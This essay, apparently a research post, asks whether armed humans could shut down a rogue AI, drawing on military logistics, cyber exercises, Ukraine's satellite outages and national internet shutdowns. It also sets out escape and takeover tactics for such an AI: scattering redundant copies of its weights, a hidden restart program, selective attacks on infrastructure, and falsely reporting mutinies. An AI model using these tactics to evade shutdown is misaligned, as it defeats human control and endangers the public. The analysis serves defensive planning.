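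Gruetzemacher is less discouraged than Vermeer by the difficulty of turning off the whole internet, because even a partial shutdown can disrupt an AI. He also thinks hunter AIs would be more useful for neutralizing an AI than for containing it, since they can't immediately cut it off from power or computers.

A hostile AI could prepare for neutralization long before containment started. In one example, it divides its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. The program restarts the AI when it detects reports that people are lifting the restrictions. The restarted AI might run very slowly, but it would know how the first attempt had failed.

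Splitting a file across devices makes it fragile unless there are spare copies of each piece. If the weights are in 32 pieces on 32 devices, and people wipe a tenth of all devices at random, the chance that every piece survives is only 3%. With three copies of each piece on separate devices, the chance rises to 97%, and the AI needs only some extra disk space.

Gruetzemacher writes that leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely, or replacing the infected networks and computers, would almost certainly stop the AI. He doubts that people would do either unless the damage already threatened their existence. The AI would probably keep quiet meanwhile, and people short of food and medicine would see less and less reason to stay disconnected.

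He would make a shutdown easier to survive, for example by planning how to feed people when supply chains fail, so that leaders would be more willing to order one. He also wants large power plants to keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass over a network. However, his framework doesn't cover how people would detect the AI, confirm the threat and coordinate with other countries, the tasks that troubled players in the RAND exercise most.

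### Slower on small machines

A defender of the objection could accept nearly all of this and still argue that soldiers and police could defeat the AI by closing the large data centers, because whatever survived on home computers and phones would be too slow and weak to threaten anybody.

An AI's size could make it hard to run outside data centers. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that large models need more memory than most small devices, or even a single 80-gigabyte data-center chip, can provide, which is why companies run the leading models in cloud data centers. An AI driven out of the data centers would have to use a smaller model that fits on one computer or split the full model across many.

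A smaller model can run fast if it fits in the computer's memory, which is far quicker to read than a drive. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates the speed for a model with 70 billion weights, compressed to 38 gigabytes. A high-end Apple computer reads 400 gigabytes a second, so it produces 10 to 11 tokens a second, or about 450 words a minute. A data-center chip produces about 90 tokens a second but costs 20 times as much and uses 40 times the power. This comparison favors the Apple computer, because a data-center chip can serve many users each time it reads the weights. A copy on a good home computer could still write faster than any person, but it would be weaker because the model is smaller, and few households own such a machine.

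The full model would keep its abilities but run more slowly. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) report in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* that home connections are 500 to 2,000 times slower than the links inside a data center. They divided a model with 30 billion weights among three gaming graphics cards, first in one data center and then in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication took 17.8% of the running time in the data center and 56.6% across the three states. Their measurements imply a modest slowdown, with each step taking about 1.8 times as long across the three states as in the data center.

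The slowdown grows with the number of machines. A one-terabyte model would need at least 32 such cards, each with 32 gigabytes of memory, and every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each of the 31 transfers between cards took 30 to 60 milliseconds, they would add one to two seconds per token. The AI would then write 20 to 45 words a minute, although it could work on dozens of texts at once. One broken connection would stop the chain until the AI found a replacement.

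Better software is reducing the penalty but has not removed it. Chen and colleagues' system produced up to 1.76 times as much text in a given time as earlier systems for scattered machines. The system in *Parallax* (2025) averaged 1.58 times as much as the systems its developers compared it with.

Closing the data centers would therefore take away much of the AI's speed advantage, which matters most when it is trying to copy itself or break through defenses before people can react. Losing speed would hinder a slow plan less, because an AI that thinks at the pace of a typist can still send emails, move money and hire people, and thousands of such chains could do so at once.

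Closing every data center would also deprive the defenders of computing power. Vermeer's hunters outmatch a scattered AI only if people keep some large data centers running and keep the AI out of them. A partial shutdown works best when people can tell infected sites from clean ones, which the players in the RAND exercise had no way to do.

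## How far armies depend on civilian networks

Every shutdown described so far ends with people going to a building and switching something off. One reply to the objection is that an AI could stop them from getting there by disrupting the civilian networks that armies now use to move, supply and command their forces. American generals openly describe this dependence. But it is strongest in wars overseas, and sending soldiers to a data center an hour's drive from their barracks is much simpler.

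### Railroads, shipping lines and utilities

The US Transportation Command moves American forces and supplies around the world. Its commander, General Randall Reed, told the Senate in March that more than 85% of the country's combat power is in the continental United States (*Statement of General Randall Reed*, 2026). Before a tank based there can fight in Europe, a railroad usually has to carry it to a port and a crew has to load it onto a ship. Commercial ships provide nearly 20% of the wartime capacity for carrying a force's dry cargo overseas, and more than 95% of the capacity for the dry supplies that follow by sea.

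The command also relies on commercial aircraft. New Kerala's *Pentagon Chiefs Detail Global Military Deployments, Stress Allied Support* (2026) quotes Reed as saying about 40% of the command's everyday flying is commercial. An earlier commander, General Darren McDew, said commercial carriers supplied 90% of the capacity to take troops to war. He considered those companies too vulnerable to cyberattack, according to Nextgov's *Transcom head warns of cyber risks to civilian infrastructure* (2018).

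The companies have to be able to read the military's instructions, so much of the planning happens on ordinary networks. More than a decade ago, General William Fraser, who then led the command, told Congress that it handled 90% of its deployment and distribution transactions in cyberspace, many of them on unclassified and commercial systems (ExecutiveGov). Defense Daily's *TRANSCOM Fighting Increasing Cyber Attacks* reported that the command seemed to be the most attacked in the American military, at least partly for this reason.

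The command is now automating more of this work. Reed's staff are introducing a transportation management system and have found ways to cut manual tasks by 95%. They want the system fully available to users by fiscal year 2030. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that the war with Iran was speeding up the command's use of AI in logistics planning. A rogue AI that broke into such tools could send fuel or ammunition to the wrong port, and planners who had stopped doing the work by hand might take longer to notice.

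Military bases also need civilian utilities. The US Army has about 288 camps, posts and stations, and the overwhelming majority get their power, water, gas and telecommunications from private companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Facing growing threats, Army hosts Defense Critical Infrastructure summit to boost installation* (2026). In May 2026, officials and utility companies met at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, where the headquarters must be able to send units anywhere in the world within 18 hours. They worked through a scenario in which drones attacked the base, hackers contaminated its water with E. coli, and a city worker clearing debris accidentally cut a fiber-optic cable needed for crisis communications. The organizers complained that agencies and companies kept different lists of critical facilities.

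Human hackers have already gained the kind of access a rogue AI would want. *Military Mobility Depends on Secure Critical Infrastructure* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), describes how a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon got into American transportation, energy and water systems and could have planted destructive software there. FDD is a Washington think tank that campaigns for more federal spending on protecting such systems. Two retired officers connected with it, Mark Montgomery and Mike Minihan, argue in The Cipher Brief's *America's Military Plans Depend on Infrastructure It Doesn't Secure* (2026) that China could gain an advantage by delaying American forces, without having to destroy them. They describe a deployment in which the soldiers, ships and aircraft are ready but the cargo lists are wrong and the trains are slow.

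### A brigade stuck in port

To find out how late a force might be, the Army Cyber Institute, a research center at West Point, has run exercises called Jack Voltaic since 2016. In them, city officials, companies and military units respond to a simulated cyberattack. The first took place in New York, and the second, in 2018, combined a cyberattack on Houston with a hurricane. Cyber Florida's *Successful Multi-Sector Cyber Exercise Strengthens Tampa Bay Preparedness* (2026) describes the latest, in May 2026, in which simulated hackers took over water systems around Tampa, with possible effects on a nearby air base and two major military headquarters.

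Jack Voltaic 3.0 is the most useful exercise for judging the objection, because it dealt with moving soldiers' equipment. Because of the pandemic, a planned three-day gathering became two one-day online events, one for Charleston, South Carolina, on September 22, 2020, and one for Savannah, Georgia, on September 24 (Army Cyber Institute's *Jack Voltaic 3.0*). That month's sessions drew more than 200 people from 60 organizations, including port authorities, power companies, the Coast Guard, police forces and an army transportation battalion.

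In the story, a crisis in Europe leads the president to send an armored task force with about 2,300 pieces of equipment. Getting it to the port takes four trains of 50 cars each, 100 to 150 trucks and 20 groups of military vehicles. The trouble starts small, with port gates that sometimes fail to open and a wave of fraudulent emails. Traffic jams follow, along with false cargo lists, gas and electricity failures, and protests stirred up on social media. Finally, someone tampers with a ship's loading plan, and the ship tips far enough to drop containers into the shipping channel. In both cities, the officials in charge closed the port.

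In *Jack Voltaic 3.0 Cyber Research Report*, Mitchell, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) counted about 280 pieces of equipment that these events would have delayed or stopped, roughly an eighth of the force. They also estimated the chance that the whole force would reach Europe by its 28-day deadline. For each step, they set a shortest, a longest and a typical duration, based on what the participants had told them. They assumed, for example, that clearing the channel would take 6 to 21 days, and typically 7. A computer drew a random duration for each step and worked out the total, repeating this 10,000 times for each of the commander's options.

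| Option | Arrives within 28 days | Within 35 days | Within 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the port, channel clear | 77% | over 99% | 100% |
| Stay at the port, channel blocked | 23% | 80% | 97% |
| Move to a port 200 miles away | 1% | 57% | 95% |
| Move to a port 1,000 miles away | under 1% | 32% | 85% |

Cleaning up the software problems alone usually left enough time to meet the deadline. The containers in the channel did more damage, and moving to another port was the worst choice because the army would need new contracts for ships, trains and trucks. An intelligent attacker could try to frighten a commander into making that choice, or attack the second port too. But even in the table's worst case, the force probably arrives within 40 days. That delay could lose a war over Taiwan, but it would not disarm the army.

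These percentages depend on the participants' estimates of how long repairs take. The organizers also assumed that the attackers were already inside the systems, so the exercise shows what would follow from a successful attack but gives little evidence of how likely one is. Nobody attacked the telephone or data networks directly. But the attackers needed almost no access to military systems beyond some email accounts. In *The Army Cyber Institute*, Colonel Jeff Erickson, the institute's director at the time, lists as a main finding that a sophisticated adversary can delay a deployment without directly targeting any military network.

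The most worrying result may be how slowly the players saw what was happening. They knew they were in a cyber exercise, yet many were reluctant to say that a cyberattack had begun, and they were more confident about handling crashes and spills. By the time they would call it a coordinated attack, the damage was extensive and they had little hope of learning who was behind it. The objection's first condition is that people recognize the threat, and the players failed to meet it while every phone still worked.

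### Three communications failures in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows what happens to soldiers when their connections fail. Both sides have relied on commercial satellite internet and have lost it in three ways.

| Event | How long it lasted | What units lost | How they coped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack of the satellite company Viasat, February 24, 2022 | Hours for the attack, more than a month for some repairs | Satellite internet at the start of the invasion | Land lines and other channels, later Starlink |
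| Starlink software failure, July 24–25, 2025 | About two and a half hours | Live video and data links along the whole front | Delayed some missions and flew others without video |
| Cutoff of unregistered Starlink terminals used by Russia, early February 2026 | Open-ended | Much of their front-line coordination, and links to some drones | Radio, then Russian satellite terminals and local relay networks |

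The Viasat attack began at about 5 a.m. Kyiv time, as Russia invaded. Hackers had entered the company's network through a badly configured remote-access gateway. Modems in Ukraine flooded part of the network with malicious traffic. One to two hours later, modems across Europe began to drop out, and most of the losses came within 45 minutes (*Viasat Ukraine Case Study*). The hackers had overwritten data that the modems needed to connect. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) counts several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, but adds that most of the network's users noticed nothing. When the company published this account on March 30, it was still bringing customers back online, according to TechTarget's *Viasat confirms cyber attack on Ukraine customers*.

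How much this hurt the Ukrainian army is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence and says it caused a loss of military communications. Steinbrecher, in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, cites a Reuters report in which the Ukrainian official Victor Zhora spoke of a "huge loss in communications". Zhora later explained that the army had mainly used land lines and kept satellite links as a backup. The loss did not keep Ukrainian forces from fighting, since they stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv within weeks.

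By 2025 Ukrainian units depended on thousands of terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. At 10:41 p.m. on July 24, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down across the entire front (Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025)). Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that crews postponed some missions, flew others without a video feed, and used attack drones for scouting. A SpaceX executive quoted in Protz's *Starlink back online overnight* (2025) said that internal software running the core of the network had failed; no enemy was involved. UNN's *Commander of the SBS "Madyar" reported on the suspension of Starlink's operation* describes another outage along the whole front, at 7:28 one morning, after which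 service gradually returned.

A two-and-a-half-hour outage did not break the Ukrainian army, but it would give a rogue AI time to act. If its own connection stayed up, the AI could send the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples 11 times over a 10-gigabit link.

In the third case, the cutoff was deliberate. Russian forces had acquired thousands of Starlink terminals, often by having front people in other countries open the accounts. In early 2026, SpaceX began by blocking terminals moving faster than 90 kilometers per hour, to stop Russia from steering long-range drones with them. On February 2, Ukraine's defense minister announced a whitelist of approved terminals and said every other terminal in the country would lose service (The Insider). Ukraine said on February 5 that the Russians had lost access (The Washington Times, 2026), although some reports put the start of the cutoff a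 few days earlier.

Accounts of the first days of the Starlink restrictions agree that Russian command suffered. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* quotes a Russian military channel reporting a "massive failure of terminals". In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown*, members of Ukrainian units describe command and control as the worst hit, and Russian units with no backup nearby lost contact completely. Other Russian units went back to radio. In *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander says he could now listen to Russian drone pilots.

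Russian forces took days to begin adapting, and the changes took weeks to have much effect. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reports that the forces used mostly traditional communications until February 9, when a Ukrainian radio specialist said they had begun to deliver large numbers of their own satellite terminals. They also extended their mesh networks, in which radios relay signals to one another, to guide drones. In mid-February, RBC-Ukraine still reported that the substitutes worked poorly.

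Estimates of the military effect of blocking Russia's Starlink terminals vary and come mostly from Ukraine. A General Staff source reported fewer Russian attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). BBC's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* includes an estimate that Russia lost half its capacity to attack, though the BBC thought it too early to judge. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), Ukrainian counterattacks retook 201 square kilometers from February 11 to 15. That is a tiny share of the territory Russia occupies.

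An army that loses its best network gets worse at coordinated attacks, and units that never prepared a substitute may lose contact altogether. But the Russian soldiers kept their weapons and mostly held their positions, and they were facing another army that could exploit their confusion. An AI with purely digital power has no infantry to attack with while soldiers restore their communications, unless it has found people to fight for it.

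### Which tasks need a network

Sending a brigade to Europe requires ships, trains, contracts and a month of coordination, but disabling a nearby data center might take only a few dozen people with vehicles, cutting tools and a map, plus someone who knows how to stop the generators. Fort Belvoir, an army post in Virginia, is less than 50 kilometers in a straight line from the data centers of Loudoun County. A truck with a full tank can make the trip without a port, a contractor or a database, and fit soldiers could walk there in a day.

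Reed's 85% means that most American forces would have to cross an ocean to fight a war in Asia. But they are already in the right country for a shutdown in the United States, where a large share of the world's AI computing takes place. American troops could not quickly reach machines abroad, so another country's soldiers or police would have to act.

Troops would be scarce only if they didn't know which sites to go to. Suppose cutting off and guarding each site takes three shifts of 40 people. For 300 sites, that is 36,000 people, under 3% of the 1.3 million Americans on active duty. If officials could not tell which sites mattered and decided to occupy 5,000, they would need 600,000 people, or almost half.

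Some parts of a shutdown therefore depend on networks far more than others do. The times below are rough estimates for a country whose civilian data and telephone networks have failed but whose armed units still have vehicles and stored fuel.

| When the task fails | Tasks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes or hours | Tracing the AI to particular servers; flying drones over long distances; coordinating hundreds of units that have no prior plan | These need live data, or answers to questions that nobody foresaw |
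| Within days or weeks | Feeding and fueling a large cordon; replacing broken equipment; moving a heavy force overseas | Stocks run out, and suppliers no longer know what to send where |
| Not because of the networks | Driving to a known site nearby, cutting its cables and stopping its generators | The people, tools and fuel are already there |

The last row assumes that the unit has an address and an order. These correspond to the second and fourth of the six conditions, locating the machines and getting the order through, and an attack on networks makes both harder to meet. Investigators may never find out which of several thousand buildings the AI is in if the networks fail before they have traced it. A printed map of every large data center would help with a broad shutdown, but it would not show where an AI has rented a few servers.

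### Radio, paper and orders written in advance

Soldiers can pass on orders without civilian networks. American units' communications plans list four methods in order of preference, so a unit that loses its satellite link might turn to one type of radio, then another, and finally to a messenger. Each method has limits, and those of radio are easy to calculate.

Ordinary vehicle radios reach roughly as far as the horizon. Their range in kilometers is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. Two truck radios with antennas 3 meters up have a range of about 14 kilometers over flat ground. If one antenna is on a 100-meter mast, the range grows to about 48 kilometers, just enough to reach Loudoun County from Fort Belvoir. Shortwave radio reaches much farther because the upper atmosphere reflects it back to the ground. It carries little data, but enough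 for a short order. At 75 bits per second, the slowest setting on some military equipment, a message of 200 characters takes about 21 seconds.

The receiver also has to know that the order is genuine, which is harder when an AI can imitate a general's voice. Encryption helps if people load the keys into the radios by hand and keep those keys off any network. An older solution is a printed code table, from which the receiver reads out a challenge and the sender has to give the matching letter. A forger who guesses has a 1 in 26 chance of being right once and a 1 in 17,576 chance of being right three times in a row. Hacking can't reveal a table that exists only on paper, although someone could be paid to photograph it.

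Couriers are slow but hard to hack. They could carry a signed order and a code table to a site some hours away. A delay of hours would be far too long to stop an AI with a working connection from copying itself, so couriers are more useful in a long campaign against an AI that people have already cut off.

Governments can also write orders before a crisis. British prime ministers leave handwritten letters aboard the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling the commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A military unit near a data center could keep a similar sealed order listing what to cut and describing the signal to act. The unit would then need much less communication during the crisis, though its soldiers might still disobey.

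An order that took effect automatically after a period of silence would be dangerous. If 300 units each accidentally lost contact for long enough to trigger it once every five years, there would be 60 false alarms a year, each sending a unit against a data center. The Starlink failure of July 2025 would have triggered many at once if the units had relied on Starlink alone. Requiring a spoken signal with a code would be safer, but units could then act only if the signal reached them.

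Armies practice for lost communications. Reed expects command and control to suffer in a major war, and writes that the command puts its staff through demanding exercises with disrupted logistics. The known gaps are mostly in coordination between the military and outside organizations. In 2025 FDD recommended national and local exercises in which companies help to mobilize forces during a cyberattack, and in July 2026 The Cipher Brief was still urging the country to practice with degraded communications and corrupted data. Montgomery and Minihan complain that many of the people who would have to cooperate in an emergency would be meeting for the first time.

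Jack Voltaic 3.0 shows how little such practice had covered. The players discussed a national emergency over Microsoft Teams, which kept working throughout. Afterward, Mitchell and colleagues advised cities to study how a complete communications blackout would affect their fire departments, water supply and sewers, and the Army Cyber Institute recommended preparing backup channels. Some fallbacks looked easy. Port staff could check identity cards by hand if the gates failed, although military trucks might end up on the commercial side of the port. The army's transport staff said that losing a cell phone signal would be only an annoyance to the railroads. But other participants worried about losing communications, and railroads increasingly send operating data over the same networks.

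The exercises have also been short of money. AFCEA's *What Does the Future Hold for Jack Voltaic Cyber Exercise?* reports that they influenced the army's operations manual, but that funding from Congress had run out and the institute was looking for partners. The institute did find some, as the 2026 exercise in Tampa shows.

The weakest link in a last-resort shutdown could be a power company or a data center operator. A battalion may have encrypted radios and a generator, while the utility crew it needs relies on mobile phones and an internet-connected control room. Giving a few dozen utilities and data centers military radios and code tables would cost far less than protecting the whole transport system.

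### Attacking the grid it runs on

An AI that crippled the army by bringing down civilian infrastructure would endanger itself, because data centers use the same power grid, fiber-optic cables and fuel suppliers as military bases. Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee in April 2026 about threats to data centers, telecommunications and satellites together. Hacking one of them often affects the others.

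In a large blackout, a data center would soon run out of stored diesel. A big generator burns about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs 600,000 liters a day, or about 20 tanker trucks. People have to refine the fuel, pump it, schedule the deliveries and drive the trucks. If the AI has wrecked the networks that coordinate this work, the trucks may not come, and the AI would then have carried out much of the last-resort shutdown itself.

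Losing the communications networks would hurt a digitally powerful AI sooner than it would hurt an army. An AI with only digital power needs a network to send orders, pay helpers, copy itself and coordinate its copies. Soldiers without a network still have trucks and weapons. If the networks failed completely and stayed down, the balance would shift toward the humans, as people who think armed humans can always pull the plug expect.

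An AI would therefore try to attack selectively. It could corrupt military cargo lists or block the phones of a few hundred officers, and leave the power on. The three Ukrainian cases suggest that this is possible but takes either luck or control of the network. The Viasat hackers hit one section of the company's service and spared most users, but they still disrupted 5,800 wind turbines, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The turbines were in Germany, which was not at war with Russia. SpaceX could separate Russian users from Ukrainian ones much more precisely because it ran the service and had a list of approved terminals. An AI in control of such a company's systems could single out an army's users in the same way.

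If the AI attacks narrowly and leaves most of the network working for its own use, people can often use the network too. Officers whose secure email fails can telephone, and a transport office whose database is wrong can call the port. The AI might listen to those calls or fake them, but it would have to keep up with thousands of people improvising. A broader attack would cut off more of them, but it would also do more harm to the AI.

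An AI spread across many countries could avoid this choice. If it had equal capacity in 30 countries, it could black out one of them and lose only about 3% of its computing power. People in that country would lose their electricity, and only the copies on their territory would stop. Shared dependence on infrastructure thus protects the world as a whole better than it protects any single country. The AI could also wait longer than people could, since weights on an unplugged drive need no electricity, while a city without power may run short of clean water within days.

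People can use selective cutoffs as well. Russia had spread its terminals among many units and registered them under other people's names, much as a rogue AI might hide its rented servers. SpaceX disconnected every terminal that nobody had vouched for, so it did not have to find each Russian one. OSW reports that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered theirs in time. If a country's internet providers could do the same, they could cut off unapproved machines before anyone had located the AI, which would partly make up for a failure of the second condition. But this would not stop an AI running on an approved machine, and before the emergency somebody would have to draw up the list of approved machines and keep the AI from changing it.

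## Whether soldiers would obey orders to destroy civilian networks

Even if soldiers receive their orders and reach a data center, someone still has to go in and cut the cables. People who argue that armed humans can always pull the plug rarely ask whether soldiers would do it, since armies train them to follow orders. No army has ever had to shut down a rogue AI, but several governments have cut off a whole country's communications, and several armies have refused to attack their own citizens. These cases provide some evidence about when armed people obey orders.

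### Rifles and wire cutters in Myanmar

In the early hours of February 1, 2021, Myanmar's army, under General Min Aung Hlaing, arrested the country's elected leaders and sent soldiers to the phone and internet companies. The soldiers carried rifles and wire cutters, according to a *New York Times* report that Deccan Herald republished. They ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and they also cut wires themselves without knowing what the wires were for.

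When staff at one data center in Myanmar resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors to intimidate them, according to Reuters' *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021). Telenor (2021), a Norwegian company with 18 million customers in the country, called the event a "forced nationwide network shutdown" in its public log of official orders.

The blackout lasted less than a day. By midday the internet monitor NetBlocks (2021) measured Myanmar's connectivity at 75% of its ordinary level. Reuters' *Myanmar banks to shut temporarily* (2021) reported that the country's banks had agreed to stop all services that Monday because of the poor connections. Manufacturers had also closed their factories. Crisis Group's *Myanmar's Military Struggles to Control the Virtual Battlefield* (2021) concludes that this chaos forced the army to restore access by early afternoon.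 The next day medical workers used Facebook to launch a civil disobedience movement against the new rulers.

So the soldiers obeyed, and the technicians obeyed the soldiers. The shutdown ended because it cost too much, which is part of the sixth condition.

Over the following weeks the army got the same result by giving official orders to the mobile operators. On February 6 the communications ministry, under a serving admiral, ordered them to shut down their data networks. Telenor complied, explaining in *Data network restored in Myanmar* (2021) that it had to follow local law. It restored the network the next day, when the ministry told it to. The companies also obeyed orders to shut down nightly and, in March, to halt all mobile data. Executives who protested risked losing their licenses. An industry source told Reuters that everyone knew that if a company refused, the army could "just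 come in with guns and cut the wires."

In March, police officers began fleeing to India and telling reporters they had refused to shoot at protesters, but none of the accounts of the data center raids mentions a soldier who refused to cut a cable.

The raids were crude, but the army only wanted to keep most people offline. Soldiers trying to isolate an AI would have to cut every connection, because the AI needs only one. If a site has four fiber-optic routes, and soldiers without expert help have a 90% chance of finding each one, they will find all four only 66% of the time. A cooperative technician could point out every route in a few minutes, so the soldiers would want the staff's help.

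An organized opponent can partly work around a shutdown, as rebels did during an earlier one in Myanmar. In June 2019 the civilian government, at the army's request, stopped mobile internet service in parts of Rakhine and Chin states, where the army was fighting the Arakan Army, a rebel force. Crisis Group judges that the shutdown mostly succeeded in disrupting the rebels' command and control and probably helped reduce their large attacks. But fiber connections kept working in several towns, and the rebels used satellite phones more.

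### Shutdowns without soldiers in Egypt and Iran

The Egyptian government cut off communications in January 2011 by telling companies to do it. Three days into the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak, it blacked out 91% of the country's internet networks, according to Silicon UK's *Internet Blackout Costs Egypt £56m*. Vodafone and France Télécom said that the government had also told them to shut off mobile service (Radsch, 2011). Vodafone said it had no choice but to comply, an explanation that IHRB's *How should Internet and Phone Companies respond in Egypt?* (2011) criticizes. Noor, an internet provider whose clients included Coca-Cola and ExxonMobil, stayed online longer than the others before it gave in.

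The blackout lasted five days and cost Egypt about $90 million, the OECD estimated (Associated Press, *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says*, 2011). It also backfired, because people went outside to learn what was happening and the crowds grew (Hackett, *Myanmar*, 2021). In May an Egyptian court ordered Mubarak, his prime minister and his interior minister to pay 540 million pounds, roughly the OECD's figure, for the damage to the economy (CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law). The companies that had switched off the networks did not have to pay, and a higher court overturned the ruling in 2018.

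Iran has arranged its network so that very few people have to obey an order to shut it down. Nearly all of its international traffic passes through a gateway run by one state company. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that traffic began to fall sharply at 7 p.m. local time on January 8, 2026, during mass protests, and had almost stopped a little over two hours later. The gateway company had configured its equipment to discard the traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that at least 80% of Iran's blocks of internet addresses still appeared to be connected when checked with the usual monitoring tools.

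The government did need help to switch off the mobile network inside the country. Alireza Rafiei ran Irancell, an operator with about 70 million active SIM cards, and took around two hours to block phone calls after getting the order. Bloomberg's *MTN's Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026) reports that the company's state-backed shareholders replaced him with a military veteran. A cybersecurity expert quoted by L'Orient Today puts the hesitation at an hour or an hour and a half. Iran's Fars news agency presented the delay as disobedience, according to CTV News.

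That delay made little difference to a government trying to silence protesters with a shutdown that lasted until late January. But in two hours an AI could send the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples nine times over a 10-gigabit link, so a manager who hesitates before obeying may be too slow to stop an AI from copying itself.

Iran's second shutdown began after the United States and Israel attacked at the end of February and lasted 86 days. SBS (2026), citing NetBlocks, calls it the longest nationwide outage any country has had.

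| Shutdown | Who switched things off | Length | Cost | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, February 1, 2021 | Soldiers, and technicians at gunpoint | Less than a day | Banks and factories closed | Some connections, more in outlying regions |
| Egypt, January 28 to February 2, 2011 | Internet and phone companies, on government orders | 5 days | About $18 million a day | Noor, at first |
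| Iran, January 8 to 25, 2026 | The state gateway company and mobile operators | 17 days | About $34.5 million a day | Starlink in some places |
| Iran, March 1 to May 26, 2026 | The state gateway company | 86 days | $30–40 million a day, plus indirect losses | A censored domestic network, and special SIM cards |

The January cost comes from Iran's communications minister, quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*. The later figure comes from a member of the country's Chamber of Commerce, who thought indirect losses were probably twice as large, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Even without indirect losses, 86 days would cost between $2.6 billion and $3.4 billion. Filter Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) concludes that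 at the peak of the January blackout the state put containment ahead of the economy and even of its own administration. Myanmar's generals would not bear such a cost for even a day, but a government that believes it is fighting for survival evidently can.

None of these shutdowns cut everyone off. In January, people in some Iranian towns still had Starlink, which the head of NetBlocks described to Reuters (2026) as "patchy, but still there". The government also deliberately kept some people online. Senior officials had SIM cards that gave them access to the global internet, and during the second shutdown the government extended these to some professions. Officials fighting a rogue AI would want similar exceptions for hospitals, banks and themselves, and the AI would try hardest to steal those accounts.

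### When armies refused

The best-known refusals had little to do with communications. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take power. Boris Yeltsin and thousands of supporters gathered at the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and officers of Alpha, an elite KGB assault unit, refused to storm it. The defense minister withdrew the troops on August 21, after three young men had died. Yet the plotters had found KGB staff willing to cut the telephone lines at the Crimean villa where Gorbachev was on vacation. The plotters left many of the parliament building's telephone lines working, so Yeltsin could call for help.

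In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, received a spoken order to help enforce martial law against student protesters. By most accounts he asked for the order in writing and refused to lead the operation. A court-martial sent him to prison for five years. His army went in under other officers, and on the night of June 3 soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. The government had brought troops from many parts of the country, so it could replace a general who refused.

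In Tunisia, President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in January 2011 after the army declined to save him. It is doubtful that the army chief, Rachid Ammar, ever received an order to fire on crowds, though a popular story says he refused one. In Egypt, Mubarak got the phone companies to switch off their networks, but he could not get the army to clear the streets. Three days after the shutdown, on January 31, the army announced that it would not use force against the people.

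Zoltan Barany, a political scientist at the University of Texas, compared many such cases in *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016). He considers the army's cohesion the most important factor, since a divided officer corps is more likely to hesitate or split. Other factors include whether the soldiers are conscripts, how well the government has treated the army, and whether the generals think the government is legitimate. Soldiers are less willing to shoot at large, peaceful, diverse crowds than at small, violent ones. Iran's security forces, which are close to the regime, did shoot at crowds in January 2026, and thousands of people died.

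Soldiers' decisions also depend on the people around them. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana and the failed one in Moscow, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most soldiers want above all to avoid fighting their comrades, so they follow whichever side they expect the others to follow. Kevin Koehler, Dorothy Ohl and Holger Albrecht interviewed deserters from the Syrian army and found that unhappiness alone was seldom enough for a soldier to desert. Those who got away usually had help from people they trusted.

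Most of these factors make soldiers more likely to obey an order to shut down an AI. An army has no obvious reason to split over a data center, and soldiers would not normally face a crowd there, although some users might come to defend an AI they were attached to. A network failure would also make it harder for reluctant soldiers to find one another. But if soldiers do what they expect other soldiers to do, an AI could try to start a mutiny by falsely reporting that other units had already refused.

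### Harm that nobody at the site can see

Unlike a soldier who shoots a protester, a soldier who cuts a cable doesn't see the harm at once. The victims may be patients in a hospital 50 kilometers away whose doctors can no longer open their records.

Research on obedience suggests that this makes the order easier to follow. In experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When the other person was out of sight in the next room, 65% of the volunteers went to the maximum. Only 30% did so when they had to hold the person's hand on the shock plate, and about a fifth did so when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone. Later critics pointed out that some volunteers suspected the shocks were fake, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.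 Soldiers shutting down a network would not see their victims, which could make them more likely to obey, but they might receive the order by radio, which could make them less likely to.

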